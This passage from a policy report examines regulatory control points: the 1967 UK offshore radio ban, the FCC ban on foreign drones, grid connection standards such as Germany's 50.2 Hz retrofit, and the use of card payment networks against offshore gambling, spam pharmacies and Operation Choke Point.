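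The stations had never had licences, so the government had none to withdraw. A foreign ship on the high seas was largely outside British law, but many of the people who kept it running were subject to it. UK Parliament's *Marine, &c. Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967* made it an offence for British subjects to broadcast from such ships, and for people in Britain to help them. The offences included repairing the transmitter, delivering food, carrying passengers, hiring crew, supplying records, appearing as an announcer, buying advertising and publishing the programme times. Offenders faced up to two years in prison, but the Act did not punish anyone for listening.

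The ban on advertising was easy to enforce because anyone with a radio could hear who the advertisers were, and most of them had offices and reputations in Britain. Under the Act, if a broadcast implied that a firm had sponsored a programme, the firm was presumed to have advertised unless it proved otherwise. Parliament allowed some defences, such as carrying a doctor to a sick crew member or rescuing people from a sinking ship. Suppliers were guilty only if they knew, or had reasonable cause to believe, what the ship was for.

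Most of the stations went off the air on 14 August 1967, just before the Act took effect. Radio Caroline kept broadcasting with supplies from Dutch traders, whom the Act did not cover. Its two ships stopped broadcasting in March 1968, when a Dutch tug company towed them into port over unpaid bills. Offshore broadcasting revived on a smaller scale in the 1970s. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 366 Amendment 1*, a notice to shipping, still lists supplying an offshore station as an offence.

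The BBC gave many of the pirates' listeners a lawful alternative when it launched its pop station, Radio 1, on 30 September 1967. It also hired many of the pirates' presenters. Sky History's *Radio Pirates were outlawed* names Tony Blackburn and John Peel among those who had trained offshore. Radio 1 arrived less than seven weeks after the closures, so nobody can tell how long the Act would have kept pop pirates off the air without a lawful alternative.

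### Approving the device

Most people who own a phone or a drone don't hold a radio licence. Regulators check the device instead. In the United States, virtually every product that emits radio energy, deliberately or not, needs FCC authorisation, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Covered List Roundup*. A manufacturer has a new model tested, and a private certification body processes the application for the FCC. This system began as a way to prevent interference, but it also gives the FCC control over which devices companies can sell.

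The FCC keeps a "Covered List" of communications equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security, and equipment on the list cannot get new authorisations. The FCC's *Respondents' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) explains that security agencies or Congress decide which equipment poses this risk, and the FCC must then update the list.

Until late 2025 the list mostly named particular companies, such as Huawei. On 22 December 2025 the FCC added all foreign-made drones and critical components such as motors, batteries and navigation systems. The agencies feared that foreign drones could enable surveillance, data theft and attacks, and that relying on them would weaken American industry. Congress had asked only for a decision on two Chinese makers, DJI and Autel. The law firm Pillsbury points out that the ban also covers drones that American-owned companies make abroad.

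The ban applies to new models. Owners can keep flying their drones, and shops can keep selling models that already had approval, according to law firm Mayer Brown's *Foreign-Produced UAS and Critical Components Added to FCC's Covered List* (2026). But the listing also restricted changes to approved models, including software updates. In January the FCC had to issue a waiver so that manufacturers could still fix security flaws, according to Wiley Rein's *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* (2026). That month the FCC also quietly revoked some authorisations that DJI and Autel had received shortly before the ban.

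The first two exemptions soon followed, in January 2026. They covered drones on the Pentagon's "Blue" list of approved products and drones that met the Buy American standard, which requires manufacture in the United States with domestic parts making up more than 65% of the cost of components. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Exemption of Certain Uncrewed Aircraft* (2026) reproduces the Pentagon's reasons. Products on the Blue list had passed hardware checks and hacking tests. The Pentagon justified the Buy American exemption mostly as a way to build up American industry.

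Other makers can apply for a conditional approval, which requires a plan to move production to the United States. Fifteen companies had one by July 2026. That month, the FCC (2026) extended the first two exemptions to January 2028 and let conditional approvals last as long as companies kept to their plans. Toy drones were also exempt by then. In a fact sheet issued the same day as the extension, the FCC (2026) reported that over $4 billion had gone to American drone producers and related companies since December, but it did not estimate how much of that would have come without the ban.

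The FCC also began to close gaps. In July it started its first case to revoke the authorisations of a drone company, Odyssey Robot, for falsely claiming to make its drone in the United States. It also proposed to stop imports and most sales of already approved foreign drones with military uses, such as those that have thermal cameras or fly in swarms. By late October the list also covered foreign consumer routers, power inverters and advanced robots. Permanent rules for older approved equipment were still pending.

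DJI, the world's largest drone maker, asked the FCC to reconsider and sued. DJI (2026) argued that the FCC had exceeded its legal authority, skipped required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment, which protects property and due process. In a March 2026 motion, the government argued that the case was premature because FCC staff had issued the notice and the full commission had not yet reviewed it. DJI opposed the motion in April. Wiley Rein notes that the commission has no particular deadline for such reviews, though staff decisions can take effect at once. The ban can therefore do much of its damage before a court considers whether it is lawful.

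A separate case concerns DJI's place on a Pentagon list of companies that allegedly support China's military. In August an appeals court told a lower court to reconsider that listing, but the ruling left the FCC's restrictions in force (McNabb, 2026).

### What aviation rules can and can't do

The Federal Aviation Administration regulates drone flying directly. Owners must register most drones that weigh more than 250 grams, commercial pilots must pass a test, and most registered drones must broadcast their identity and position, much like a number plate. These rules apply to both old and new drones and let the police trace a careless pilot. They don't address the risk that a manufacturer could secretly collect data or disable its drones.

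The FCC's ban addresses that danger, but only for future models. If the security agencies are right, the drones already flying in the United States remain a risk for as long as they are in use. The ban also does little to prevent misuse by drone operators. When it announced the ban, the FCC (2025) cited the threat from criminals, terrorists and hostile foreign actors ahead of the 2026 World Cup, but criminals can still use an older drone or an American one.

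Testing each drone model, as the Pentagon does for its Blue list, would target the suspected fault more precisely than banning drones by country of manufacture. But it would cost more, inspectors could miss a flaw, and a malicious software update could arrive after the test.

### Pressure on broadcasters

A government that can refuse a licence can use that power against its critics. In the late 1920s Robert Shuler, a Los Angeles minister, used his church's station to accuse city officials of corruption and to attack Catholics and Jews. The Federal Radio Commission refused to renew the licence in 1931. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Trinity Methodist Church, South v. Federal Radio Com'n*, reasoning that the government may deny renewal to someone who has used a licence to broadcast defamatory and untrue material. In 1931 the Supreme Court had struck down a Minnesota law that let judges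 shut down scandalous newspapers. Newspaper publishers could therefore keep publishing and face libel suits afterwards, but a broadcaster could lose his station over what he had said on air.

Defenders of licensing reply that the law limits this power. Congress has forbidden the FCC to censor programmes, courts can review licence refusals, and in the NBC case the Supreme Court said choosing applicants by their political views would raise a "wholly different" issue. But that decision also became a basis for rules on content. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* traces the fairness doctrine, which once required broadcasters to cover opposing views on controversial issues, to the decision.

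The legal limits offer much less protection against threats. In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, criticised remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel on ABC and suggested that the FCC could act against stations that carried the show. Two large station owners, Nexstar and Sinclair, said they would stop showing it, and ABC suspended the programme. Nexstar needed the FCC's approval for a merger at the time. ABC brought Kimmel back within a week after a public outcry. The pressure reached a network through its stations, as the 1941 rules had, but this time the FCC issued no order that a court could review. Officials can put similar pressure on banks to drop lawful customers.

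## Grid connection rules for small generators

Radio regulators mostly used their licences to keep people out. In electricity, Congress forced the owners of the infrastructure to let people in.

To sell electricity from solar panels, the owner has to send it over wires that belong to someone else, usually a utility company. The utility has to approve the connection, a process called interconnection, and the generator has to meet technical conditions, such as shutting off quickly enough after a fault. A utility that owns power stations has a motive to refuse, because every small generator it connects takes some of its sales.

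### The duty to connect

In 1978, during the energy crisis, Congress passed the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act (PURPA). Section 210 required utilities to buy power from small plants of up to 80 megawatts (MW) that ran mainly on renewable sources or waste, and from cogeneration plants, which make electricity and useful heat from the same fuel. It also let regulators exempt many of these producers from the heavy regulation applied to utilities.

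Congress capped the price at the utility's "avoided cost", meaning what it would otherwise have spent to generate the power or buy it elsewhere. If one more kilowatt-hour from gas would have cost a utility 6 cents, regulators could not make it pay a small producer more than 6 cents. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, required utilities to pay the full avoided cost.

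Utilities sued, arguing that customers should get a share of the savings and that FERC could not make them connect a producer without a hearing in each case. An appeals court agreed on both points, but the Supreme Court reversed it in 1983. The ruling on connection mattered as much as the one on price, because a utility that could demand a hearing over every small windmill could have made most of the owners give up.

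States calculated the avoided cost, and some got it badly wrong. In the early 1980s California offered long-term contracts with prices based on forecasts of expensive fuel. Fuel then got cheaper, but customers kept paying the higher prices for years. In 2005 Congress let FERC release utilities from the duty to buy where small producers could sell in a competitive market. By then PURPA had opened the market, and independent companies were building a large share of new American power plants.

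### From switching off to staying on

Small generators also needed common technical rules. In 2003 the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published IEEE 1547, a standard for connecting generators of up to about 10 MW to local distribution lines. NRECA's *Guide to the IEEE 1547-2018 Standard and Its Impacts on Cooperatives* (2019), written for customer-owned utilities, explains that such generators were then so rare that their effects were almost entirely local, and that the safety of workers and the public was the top priority.

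The main danger was islanding, in which generators keep part of the grid live after the utility cuts the power. If rooftop panels kept part of a street live after a storm brought down a line, for example, a repair worker could touch a wire that should be dead. The 2003 standard therefore required generators in an island to shut down within two seconds.

A solar panel's inverter, which converts the panel's direct current into the grid's alternating current, can only measure voltage and frequency where it connects, so it can't directly detect a fallen line. The American grid runs at 60 hertz (Hz), and the 2003 standard called for inverters to disconnect after a fairly small departure from that frequency. It also let owners choose even tighter settings, such as an immediate shutdown at 59.9 Hz.

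This works for one house, but it is dangerous with a million. Frequency is nearly the same across an interconnected grid, so a power shortage that lowers it affects every generator at once. If they all disconnect, the shortage gets worse. The engineers had little reason to worry about this in 2003, when solar capacity was less than 1% of its 2020 level, according to NREL's *Study Sheds Light on New IEEE Standard 1547-2018 Categories* (2020).

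The IEEE amended the standard in 2014 to let generators stay connected through a disturbance, which engineers call riding through it. The 2018 revision made this compulsory. NRECA's comparison of the default settings shows how much changed:

| | 2003 standard, 30 kilowatts or less | 2018 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Low frequency | Off in 0.16 seconds below 59.3 Hz | Off in 300 seconds below 58.5 Hz, or 0.16 seconds below 56.5 Hz |
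| High frequency | Off in 0.16 seconds above 60.5 Hz | Off in 300 seconds above 61.2 Hz, or 0.16 seconds above 62 Hz |

The revision kept the two-second limit on islands, so an inverter now has to keep running through a disturbance on the grid but shut down within two seconds if its section is cut off from the main grid. The revision didn't apply to generators already installed.

### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

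Germany had a similar rule and far more solar power. Requirements from 2005 and 2006 made generators on the low-voltage network, which serves homes and small businesses, switch off immediately if the frequency rose from its normal 50 Hz to 50.2 Hz. Solar power was negligible at the time. By mid-2012, according to Döring of the consulting firm Ecofys, Germany had about 31 gigawatts of solar power, about 70% of it on the low-voltage network.

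A blackout could have happened like this:

1. On a sunny day, a major line fails somewhere in Europe and leaves Germany with more power than it can use. The frequency rises.
2. At 50.2 Hz the solar inverters switch off, all within a fraction of a second.
3. The surplus turns into a huge shortage. The economics ministry's web page, BMWi's *Grid-related ancillary services*, puts the possible loss at around 9 GW, and Döring's worst case was 14 GW. The European grid had enough reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3 GW.
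4. The frequency plunges. At about 49 Hz, automatic systems start cutting off whole districts to save the rest of the grid.

The 50.2 Hz trigger was realistic because the grid frequency in Germany had reached it during the Italian blackout of 2003 and a European grid failure in 2006, when there were far fewer solar panels to switch off.

The best fix was for inverters to reduce their output gradually. *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen* (Döring, Beier and colleagues, 2018), a later study for the ministry, assumed that properly set generators cut output by 4% for every tenth of a hertz above 50.2 Hz. At 50.3 Hz, 14 GW of solar power would then fall by about 0.56 GW instead of shutting off entirely. For inverters that couldn't do this, *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), by the German network technology forum FNN, proposed giving different models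 different shut-off frequencies so that they would shut off in groups.

Germany easily changed the rule for new systems in 2011 and 2012. Existing systems had to be visited, because few small ones had remote access. In July 2012 the government ordered a retrofit of systems larger than 10 kilowatts that had started up since September 2005. The FNN study counted about 315,000 of these and estimated the cost at €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €560 each, excluding the administrative costs of network operators and manufacturers. In most cases an electrician only had to update the software or change a setting. Electricity customers paid for the retrofit through their bills, and owners who refused to cooperate could lose the subsidised price for their solar power.

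Electricians could complete at most about 11,000 systems a month. The deadline was the end of 2014, but in August of that year pv magazine (2014) reported that they had finished only about half of some 400,000 systems. The work was complete by the end of 2018 and covered about 500,000 systems with a combined capacity of 14.5 GW.

The studies also found that wind farms, biomass plants and other generators with a total capacity of 27 GW would switch off if the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz, which would deepen a shortage. A second retrofit, for about 20,000 plants, started in 2015.

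Germany could not solve the problem alone, because most of continental Europe shares one grid and one frequency. Döring and colleagues found that only Germany and Italy had carried out retrofits by 2018, though Portugal had started. France, Belgium and the Czech Republic preferred to wait for their old inverters to wear out. The retrofits German customers paid for also protected neighbouring countries, while equipment in those countries still put Germany at some risk.

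### The Blue Cut fire

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in southern California burned under a corridor of high-voltage lines. Protective equipment cleared one fault in about 42 milliseconds, as it should, but solar plants across the region lost 1,178 MW of output. The *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), from NERC, the body that writes American grid reliability standards, found that the plants' inverters had stopped by themselves and that the fault hadn't disconnected any of the plants.

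About 700 MW disconnected because of a measurement error. The fault briefly distorted the voltage wave, so the inverters calculated a frequency below 57 Hz, although the real frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. Another 450 MW or so paused because the voltage dipped, and that output took about two minutes to return.

The manufacturers had set the inverters to disconnect at 57 Hz because they thought a NERC standard required it. A table in the standard had the words "instantaneous trip" beside that frequency, but NERC meant only that a generator was allowed to disconnect there to protect itself.

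These were large power plants, and NERC found no noticeable loss from rooftop systems. But the rules for rooftop systems had also affected the plants. The electrical code required solar developers to install inverters certified under a product test called UL 1741, which relied on the 2003 version of IEEE 1547. Many manufacturers used that standard's settings as the default for inverters of any size.

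NERC's report listed eleven such losses by May 2017. The manufacturer whose inverters had misread the frequency agreed to make them wait five seconds before disconnecting. The voltage problem was harder to fix. One manufacturer said 40% of its installed inverters would need major changes or replacement to keep supplying current through a voltage dip, and some manufacturers had gone out of business.

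The new rules took a decade. In *Reliability Standards To Address Inverter-Based Resources* (2023), FERC directed NERC to write them. The draft failed its third ballot of industry voters in 2024, and NERC had to call a special conference before filing the standard. FERC approved it in *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025). Older plants whose hardware can't comply are exempt until the owner replaces that hardware. The standard took effect on 1 October 2026, with later compliance dates for some plants. In the meantime, WECC, which oversees reliability in the western grid, recorded four more disturbances in 2024. The largest caused the loss of 1,046 MW of solar and wind power.

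### Why the errors add up

A connection rule can control a huge number of devices because nearly every owner wants to connect and manufacturers build to what utilities require. But any mistake in the rule also ends up in all of those devices. Suppose 400,000 solar systems produce 14 GW and each has a 1% chance of failing during a disturbance. If the failures are independent, the grid loses about 0.14 GW, which nobody would notice, but if the systems share one bad setting, it can lose all 14 GW at once.

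Letting each utility choose its own settings would avoid this, but it would split the market for inverters and create more settings that could be wrong. The FNN proposal kept a uniform rule but built variety into it. A shared test for AI agents would carry the same risk, since a flaw in it could lock lawful agents out of every website that used it at once.

### The queue

Household panels need only the local utility's approval. Larger plants joining the long-distance transmission grid must wait for the grid operator to study what new equipment the connection requires and who should pay for it. The list of waiting projects is called the interconnection queue. Seel (2025) notes in *Queued Up* that the process dates from 2003 and suited a system with fewer, larger plants.

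The queue limits new generation, although nobody designed it to. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures published in July 2026 and summarised by the American Public Power Association, projects totalling 2,061 GW were waiting at the end of 2025, more than the capacity of all the power plants now running in the country. Of the capacity that asked to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. The typical project that signed a connection agreement in 2025 had waited well over three years for it, and reaching operation took more than five years.

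Under the old procedure, grid operators studied projects one at a time in order of arrival, and holding a place cost little, so developers put in speculative requests. Suppose a line has room for three plants. The fourth in the queue triggers a $60 million upgrade and has to pay for all of it, so it drops out, and the fifth gets the same bill after another study. If one of the first three then withdraws, the operator has to redo the calculations for everyone behind it.

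FERC's Order 2023, issued in July 2023, made grid operators study projects in groups and share the costs of upgrades among them. For example, five plants in one group might pay $12 million each. The order also moved from first come, first served to first ready, first served. Developers now have to put down larger deposits and show that they control the land, and they can face penalties for withdrawing. Grid operators can face penalties for late studies.

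The queue has shrunk from a peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023, and developers withdrew more than 750 GW in 2025 alone. It is hard to say how much of this was due to Order 2023. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* cites changes in tax law and large groups of projects in two regions that had reached a decision point. Texas also signed a record volume of connection agreements in 2025, though the order does not apply to its main grid.

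Faster connection wouldn't get everything built either. *What's Delaying the Completion of Energy Projects in New York?* (2026), by the state's grid operator, NYISO, reports that more than 100 clean energy projects have cleared NYISO's connection process since 2019 and 14 of them are under construction. NYISO has some interest in blaming other obstacles, but the laboratory also found that more than 40% of capacity is withdrawn even after an agreement is signed.

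Three regional operators have added temporary fast-track programmes for plants they consider essential to reliability. This may be sensible when demand is rising, partly from large consumers such as data centres, but it gives the operators a new power, because they must judge which plants are essential. Order of arrival was a crude rule, but it left them little room for favouritism.

### Product standards and power station licences

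Governments also regulate generators directly, in very different ways depending on size. Before granting a licence, which in the United States initially lasts up to 40 years, a nuclear regulator examines each proposed reactor, its site and its operator. This review can take years. It makes sense for a few dangerous plants, but no agency could do it for 500,000 rooftop generators.

For small generators, a laboratory tests one example of each inverter model, and the result covers every copy sold. The test costs little per device but can't account for local conditions. The same inverter may be harmless on one street and raise the voltage on another that already has panels on every roof, so the utility still has to approve the connection.

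IEEE 1547 relies on both methods. It has no legal force until a state regulator or utility adopts it. Once one does, the utility can refuse to connect an inverter without the right certificate, and manufacturers build to the standard because inverters that can't be connected are hard to sell. The weakness is that few people check the settings after installation. According to Clean Energy Wire, a German reform in early 2025 required local network operators to test regularly whether they can control the solar systems on their lines.

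### Leaving the grid

People who don't like the conditions for connecting to the grid can generate their own power instead. They need enough batteries to get through dark winter days and often a spare diesel generator, and they can't sell their surplus in summer. For most households in rich countries this costs much more than a grid connection, which is why utilities and regulators can set demanding conditions.

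Leaving the grid also differs from the escape routes in earlier sections, because an inverter that isn't connected can't destabilise the grid, whatever its settings. Brinkley, by contrast, reached more Americans after he moved his broadcasts to Mexico. The rules only fail if owners stay connected and evade them, for example by plugging in panels without telling the utility. Germany and Utah have made small plug-in systems legal with little or no paperwork because they consider each one too small to matter, much as Germany's regulators did with rooftop solar in 2005.

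## Payment networks as enforcers

Most online shops take cards because refusing them would cost too much. A seller can run a website from almost any country, beyond the reach of the police where its customers live. But those customers expect to pay by card, so the seller needs a bank that can collect money through Visa or Mastercard. Governments, software companies and campaign groups have all tried to stop sellers by cutting off their access to card payments.

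### How a card payment works

A Visa or Mastercard payment has at least five parties, as McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues explain in *Priceless* (2012). They are the buyer, the seller, a bank for each, and the card network that connects the banks. Suppose someone orders $80 of pills from an online pharmacy:

1. The buyer types in a card number, and the pharmacy sends it to its own bank with the price, often through a specialist firm called a payment processor.
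2. The pharmacy's bank passes the request over the card network to the buyer's bank. The request includes a four-digit merchant category code for the type of business, such as 5912 for drug stores.
3. The buyer's bank looks at the amount, the code, the country and the buyer's balance, and approves or declines the payment. If it approves, it sets the $80 aside.
4. About a day later, the buyer's bank sends the money to the pharmacy's bank, which pays the pharmacy after taking a fee.

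Each bank can stop the payment. The buyer's bank can decline one purchase, or every purchase with a particular code. The pharmacy's bank can close the pharmacy's account, which ends its card sales until it finds another bank. The network can fine a bank for serving a prohibited seller and expel banks that keep doing it. Card payments by AI agents use the same chain, with complications that a later section covers.

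The seller's bank has the most to lose, because buyers can dispute a payment months afterwards and the bank has to cover the refund if the seller has disappeared. McCoy and colleagues report that an ordinary shop might pay under 2% of each sale in fees, while a seller in a risky trade might pay 10% or more. Banks and processors also commonly hold back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. A pharmacy with sales of $1 million a month would have $300,000 to $600,000 held back, and could lose all of it if someone accused it of a crime.

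### The gambling law of 2006

In the early 2000s, almost all the online casinos and poker rooms that took Americans' bets were based abroad. Laffey (2008), in *Risky business*, attributes this to the Justice Department's hostility, which kept the big American casinos out and left the market to secretive offshore firms, some of which later listed their shares in London.

In October 2006 Congress enlisted payment firms in enforcing gambling law by passing the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act. Congress found that gamblers mostly paid by card and wire transfer, and that enforcing gambling laws online required new mechanisms (U.S. Code, *Prohibition on Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling*). The Act made it a crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept most kinds of payment for unlawful bets, and ordered regulators to make payment firms block those payments. It did not make betting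 a crime or specify which bets were unlawful, as the legal website Gambling and the Law points out.

The Federal Reserve and the Treasury issued the detailed rule in 2008. The Federal Reserve expects most banks to rely on the merchant code for card payments, according to its guide for small firms, *Prohibition on Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling*. A bank can comply by declining any payment that has a gambling code if the buyer does not present the card in person. Cheques and wire transfers have no such code, so banks check business customers when opening their accounts. The regulators did not publish a list of illegal gambling businesses for banks to block because they doubted this would be efficient or effective (Congressional Research Service, 2009).

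The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition on Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling (Regulation GG)* (2008) requires only the recipient's bank to screen a wire transfer, and only at its American offices. This leaves a large gap, because no bank has to check money that a gambler wires directly to a casino's bank in another country.

The rule also means that banks risk little by blocking too many payments. A bank is safe from lawsuits if it reasonably believes the payment it blocks is unlawful, or if it is following the card network's policy. The regulators wrote that banks need not block lawful bets, such as those on horse races, but they did not require banks to accept them. When New Jersey licensed online casinos in 2013, many banks kept declining their customers' cards because licensed and illegal casinos had the same code. The networks later created separate codes for licensed sites.

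### What happened to online gambling

At first the law seemed to work, and the publicly traded gambling companies left the American market. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Card Playing Down Among College-Age Youth; Internet Gambling Also Declines* (2007) reports that weekly online gambling among Americans aged 18 to 22 fell from 5.8% in 2006 to 1.5% in 2007. Over the same period, the share of men that age who played cards for money every week, online or offline, fell from 16.3% to 4.4%. A poker craze was ending, so the survey doesn't show how much of the drop in online gambling was due to the law.

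The drop didn't last. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Internet Gambling Stays Low Among Youth Ages 14 to 22* (2008) reported that some young people were using third-party payment services to get around the law, and that more than 300,000 people in that age group still gambled online every week. In the center's 2010 survey, *Internet Gambling Grows Among Male Youth Ages 18 to 22*, the share of college-age men who gambled online at least monthly had risen from 4.4% to 16.0% in two years, though weekly gambling stayed at about 3%. Some respondents named horse-racing sites, which were legal. The survey's director, Dan Romer, concluded that the payment restrictions were no longer a barrier to young people.

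Poker data support the same conclusion. Fiedler and Wilcke (2012), in *The Market for Online Poker*, used records of 4.6 million online poker identities to estimate that 1.43 million Americans played for money in 2010. These players generated $973 million of the operators' $3.61 billion in worldwide revenue, making the United States by far the largest market four years after the Act.

In April 2011 federal prosecutors charged eleven people, including the founders of PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and Absolute Poker, and alleged that the companies had lied to banks so they could still collect players' money. The announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Principals of Three Largest Internet Poker Companies* (2011), describes payments disguised as purchases from hundreds of fake online shops selling things like jewellery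 and golf balls.

Banks kept finding and closing these accounts, so by late 2009 the companies had allegedly started investing in small, struggling banks that would knowingly process the payments. At SunFirst Bank in Utah, two men connected with the scheme offered $10 million for a stake of more than 30%, and the bank's vice chairman got a $20,000 "bonus".

Breaking the gambling Act carried a maximum of five years in prison, while conspiracy to commit bank and wire fraud carried thirty. So the payment rule may have helped prosecutors most by pushing the companies into a more serious crime. PokerStars settled the civil case in 2012 for $731 million without admitting wrongdoing.

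In the week after the indictments, worldwide online poker traffic fell by 22%, according to the Associated Press (2011). Americans were about a quarter of all players, so the fall is roughly what one would expect if most of them had stopped playing, though traffic and player numbers are different measures. Prosecutors had also frozen about 76 bank accounts in 14 countries and seized five domain names, so the fall shows the effect of the whole operation, not just payment blocking. Under agreements that the U.S. Department of Justice announced soon afterwards, PokerStars and Full Tilt could keep serving players abroad but could not take deposits from Americans.

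Payment blocking may work better where players have a legal alternative. Norway has state-approved operators, and Focus Gaming News' *Is Norway winning its war on unlicensed gambling?* reports that unlicensed sites' share of the country's market for the riskiest casino-style games fell from 35% in 2023 to 22–28% in 2024. The regulator credited its own actions, but these included blocking websites and restricting advertising as well as payments.

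### Following spam to the bank

Computer scientists have measured the value of banks as a control point much more precisely for junk email. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced what happens after someone clicks a link in a spam message and buys something.

Researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010 and visited the sites automatically. They kept the sites that sold medicines, replica luxury goods or pirated software, and grouped them by the business behind each one. Most spammers earn a commission, typically 30–50%, from an affiliate programme that provides the shop, takes the payment and ships the goods. The researchers then made more than 100 purchases and, with help from the bank that issued their cards, identified the sellers' banks for 76 of them.

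One order shows how spread out the business was. An email advertising Viagra led to a website whose domain name came from a Russian registrar. The machine that directed visitors to the site was in China, the site itself was in Brazil, and the payment page was in Turkey. The seller's bank was in Azerbaijan. The pills arrived from Chennai, India, ten days after the order.

The payments were far less spread out. The 76 purchases went through only 13 banks, and when the researchers weighted the programmes by how much spam advertised them, three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods. That figure assumes every site in a programme used the same bank, which was true in nearly all the test purchases.

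### Why banks were hard to replace

Concentrated supply wasn't enough to make domain registration a good control point for spam, although Sastry and colleagues listed it as one of the properties that make a good control point for AI. One Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. If it had cut the spammers off, they could have bought new names elsewhere for under a dollar each. Levchenko and colleagues argued that the cost of replacing a resource mattered as much as the number of suppliers.

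| What the seller needs | Possible suppliers | Cost and time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 each in bulk, almost immediately |
| Web server | Thousands of hosting companies and millions of hacked computers | From about $30 a month, on demand |
| Bank account for card sales | Few banks willing to take such sellers | Set-up fees and days or weeks of checks |

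There are thousands of banks, but most won't knowingly accept a business that sells unlicensed medicine, since the card networks may fine them and buyers may demand refunds. Even middlemen who specialised in risky sellers needed at least five days to set up an account. The researchers kept buying for another four months, and although many programmes changed banks, only one new bank appeared.

The researchers proposed that American banks refuse certain kinds of online payment to the few banks that served spammers. With a modest number of undercover purchases, researchers could update the list of those banks faster than sellers could open new accounts. Pressing the sellers' banks directly would probably be too slow, and it wasn't clear that selling these goods was illegal in the countries where those banks were. The researchers admitted that their own proposal would be politically difficult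 too.

### What complaints did to the sellers

From 2010, brand owners and card networks tried something similar. A software or drug company would buy its own product from a suspicious website and report the sale to Visa, which would identify the seller's bank and tell it to act or pay a fine. In June 2011 Visa also tightened its rules for online pharmacies and raised its fines.

McCoy and colleagues tracked the results over two years by placing 676 orders with 25 drug programmes and 15 software programmes, and 429 of the orders succeeded. They also had records of about 170 complaints. In nearly every case, the account named in the complaint stopped working within 30 days.

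What happened next is more interesting. McCoy and colleagues looked at 233 seller accounts that had stopped working, 48 of them after a complaint, and checked where the seller's next successful order went:

| Next order | Drugs, no complaint (141) | Drugs, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
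| Through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| None succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints against drug sellers mostly led them to switch banks, and these sellers were no more likely to stop selling than others who had lost an account. Software sellers were about twice as likely to stop after a complaint, but only 16 of their accounts drew complaints, so the figure is rough.

Other evidence supports the software result. One large software company had complained about every programme it could find, and then about each new account the programmes opened. In late November 2011, a programme called OEMPay announced that it was closing while it looked for a new bank. About a week later, someone on a Russian-speaking forum reported that every such programme had closed. Complaints about drugs were patchier, and the drug business was larger and more profitable.

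Sellers who moved to another bank still lost sales while they looked for one, and probably lost the money their old bank was holding, which could exceed $1 million. The leverage formula earlier in this report counts displaced users as unaffected by the rule, so it understates the value of a rule that makes moving expensive.

The sellers also adapted:

- Two software programmes stopped selling the complaining company's products and kept their banks, since only the owner of a brand could complain about it.
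- Some drug programmes asked new customers for a photo of their driving licence, to keep out undercover buyers. This also drove away real customers, and one affiliate reported that only about 10% of orders were going through.
- Many pharmacies began to lie about their business. In 2010 close to 90% of drug payments had the right merchant code, but by the last two months of the study about 70% had a wrong one, such as the code for a cosmetics or grocery shop.

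The false codes are a problem for any system like the gambling rule, which depends on the seller's bank coding its customers honestly. They were also risky for the sellers, because lying about the code breaks the network's rules, and a bank could close the account without a complaint from a brand owner.

Sellers who tried Western Union, PayPal or Bitcoin instead of cards did badly, since most customers wanted to pay by card. Stablecoins have made it easier to avoid card networks since 2012. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that payment pressure also limited "booters", services that knock websites offline for a fee. Results like these help explain why the economist James Broughel has defended such enforcement as a model for AI, an argument covered in the section on cloud computing and chips.

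### Operation Choke Point

For the gambling rule, Congress passed a statute, regulators published a draft and took comments, and anyone can read what banks must block. Governments can also press banks informally, through subpoenas, phone calls and hints from examiners, which leaves a blocked business with no rule to challenge.

In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and payment processors that handled money for fraudulent merchants. The department's reasoning was much like Kraakman's argument for gatekeeper liability. A dishonest merchant with people's account details can take money without permission, and can reopen under a new name whenever the authorities close it down. But the merchant needs a bank each time, and the bank can see signs of fraud, such as an unusually large share of customers demanding their money back. In January 2014 Four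 Oaks Bank, in North Carolina, agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle accusations that it had ignored such signs.

Critics thought the department's real targets were lawful businesses it disliked, above all payday lenders, who make small, short-term loans at very high interest. In *The Department of Justice's "Operation Choke Point"* (2014), the Republican-led House Oversight Committee accused the department of forcing banks to drop "entirely lawful and legitimate merchants". The committee also objected to the department's use of Section 951 of a 1989 banking law, which it said Congress had meant for punishing people who defraud banks.

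The evidence against the bank regulators was stronger. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, had published a list of "high-risk" merchants that included payday lenders and ammunition sellers as well as scams. In February 2013 one of its regional directors wrote to an Ohio bank that payday lending was generally "unacceptable for an insured depository institution", according to Bolar (2014). A second staff report from the House Oversight Committee describes a senior FDIC official who wanted the chairman's letters to Congress to mention pornography whenever they discussed payday lenders, to show how unsavoury the lenders were.

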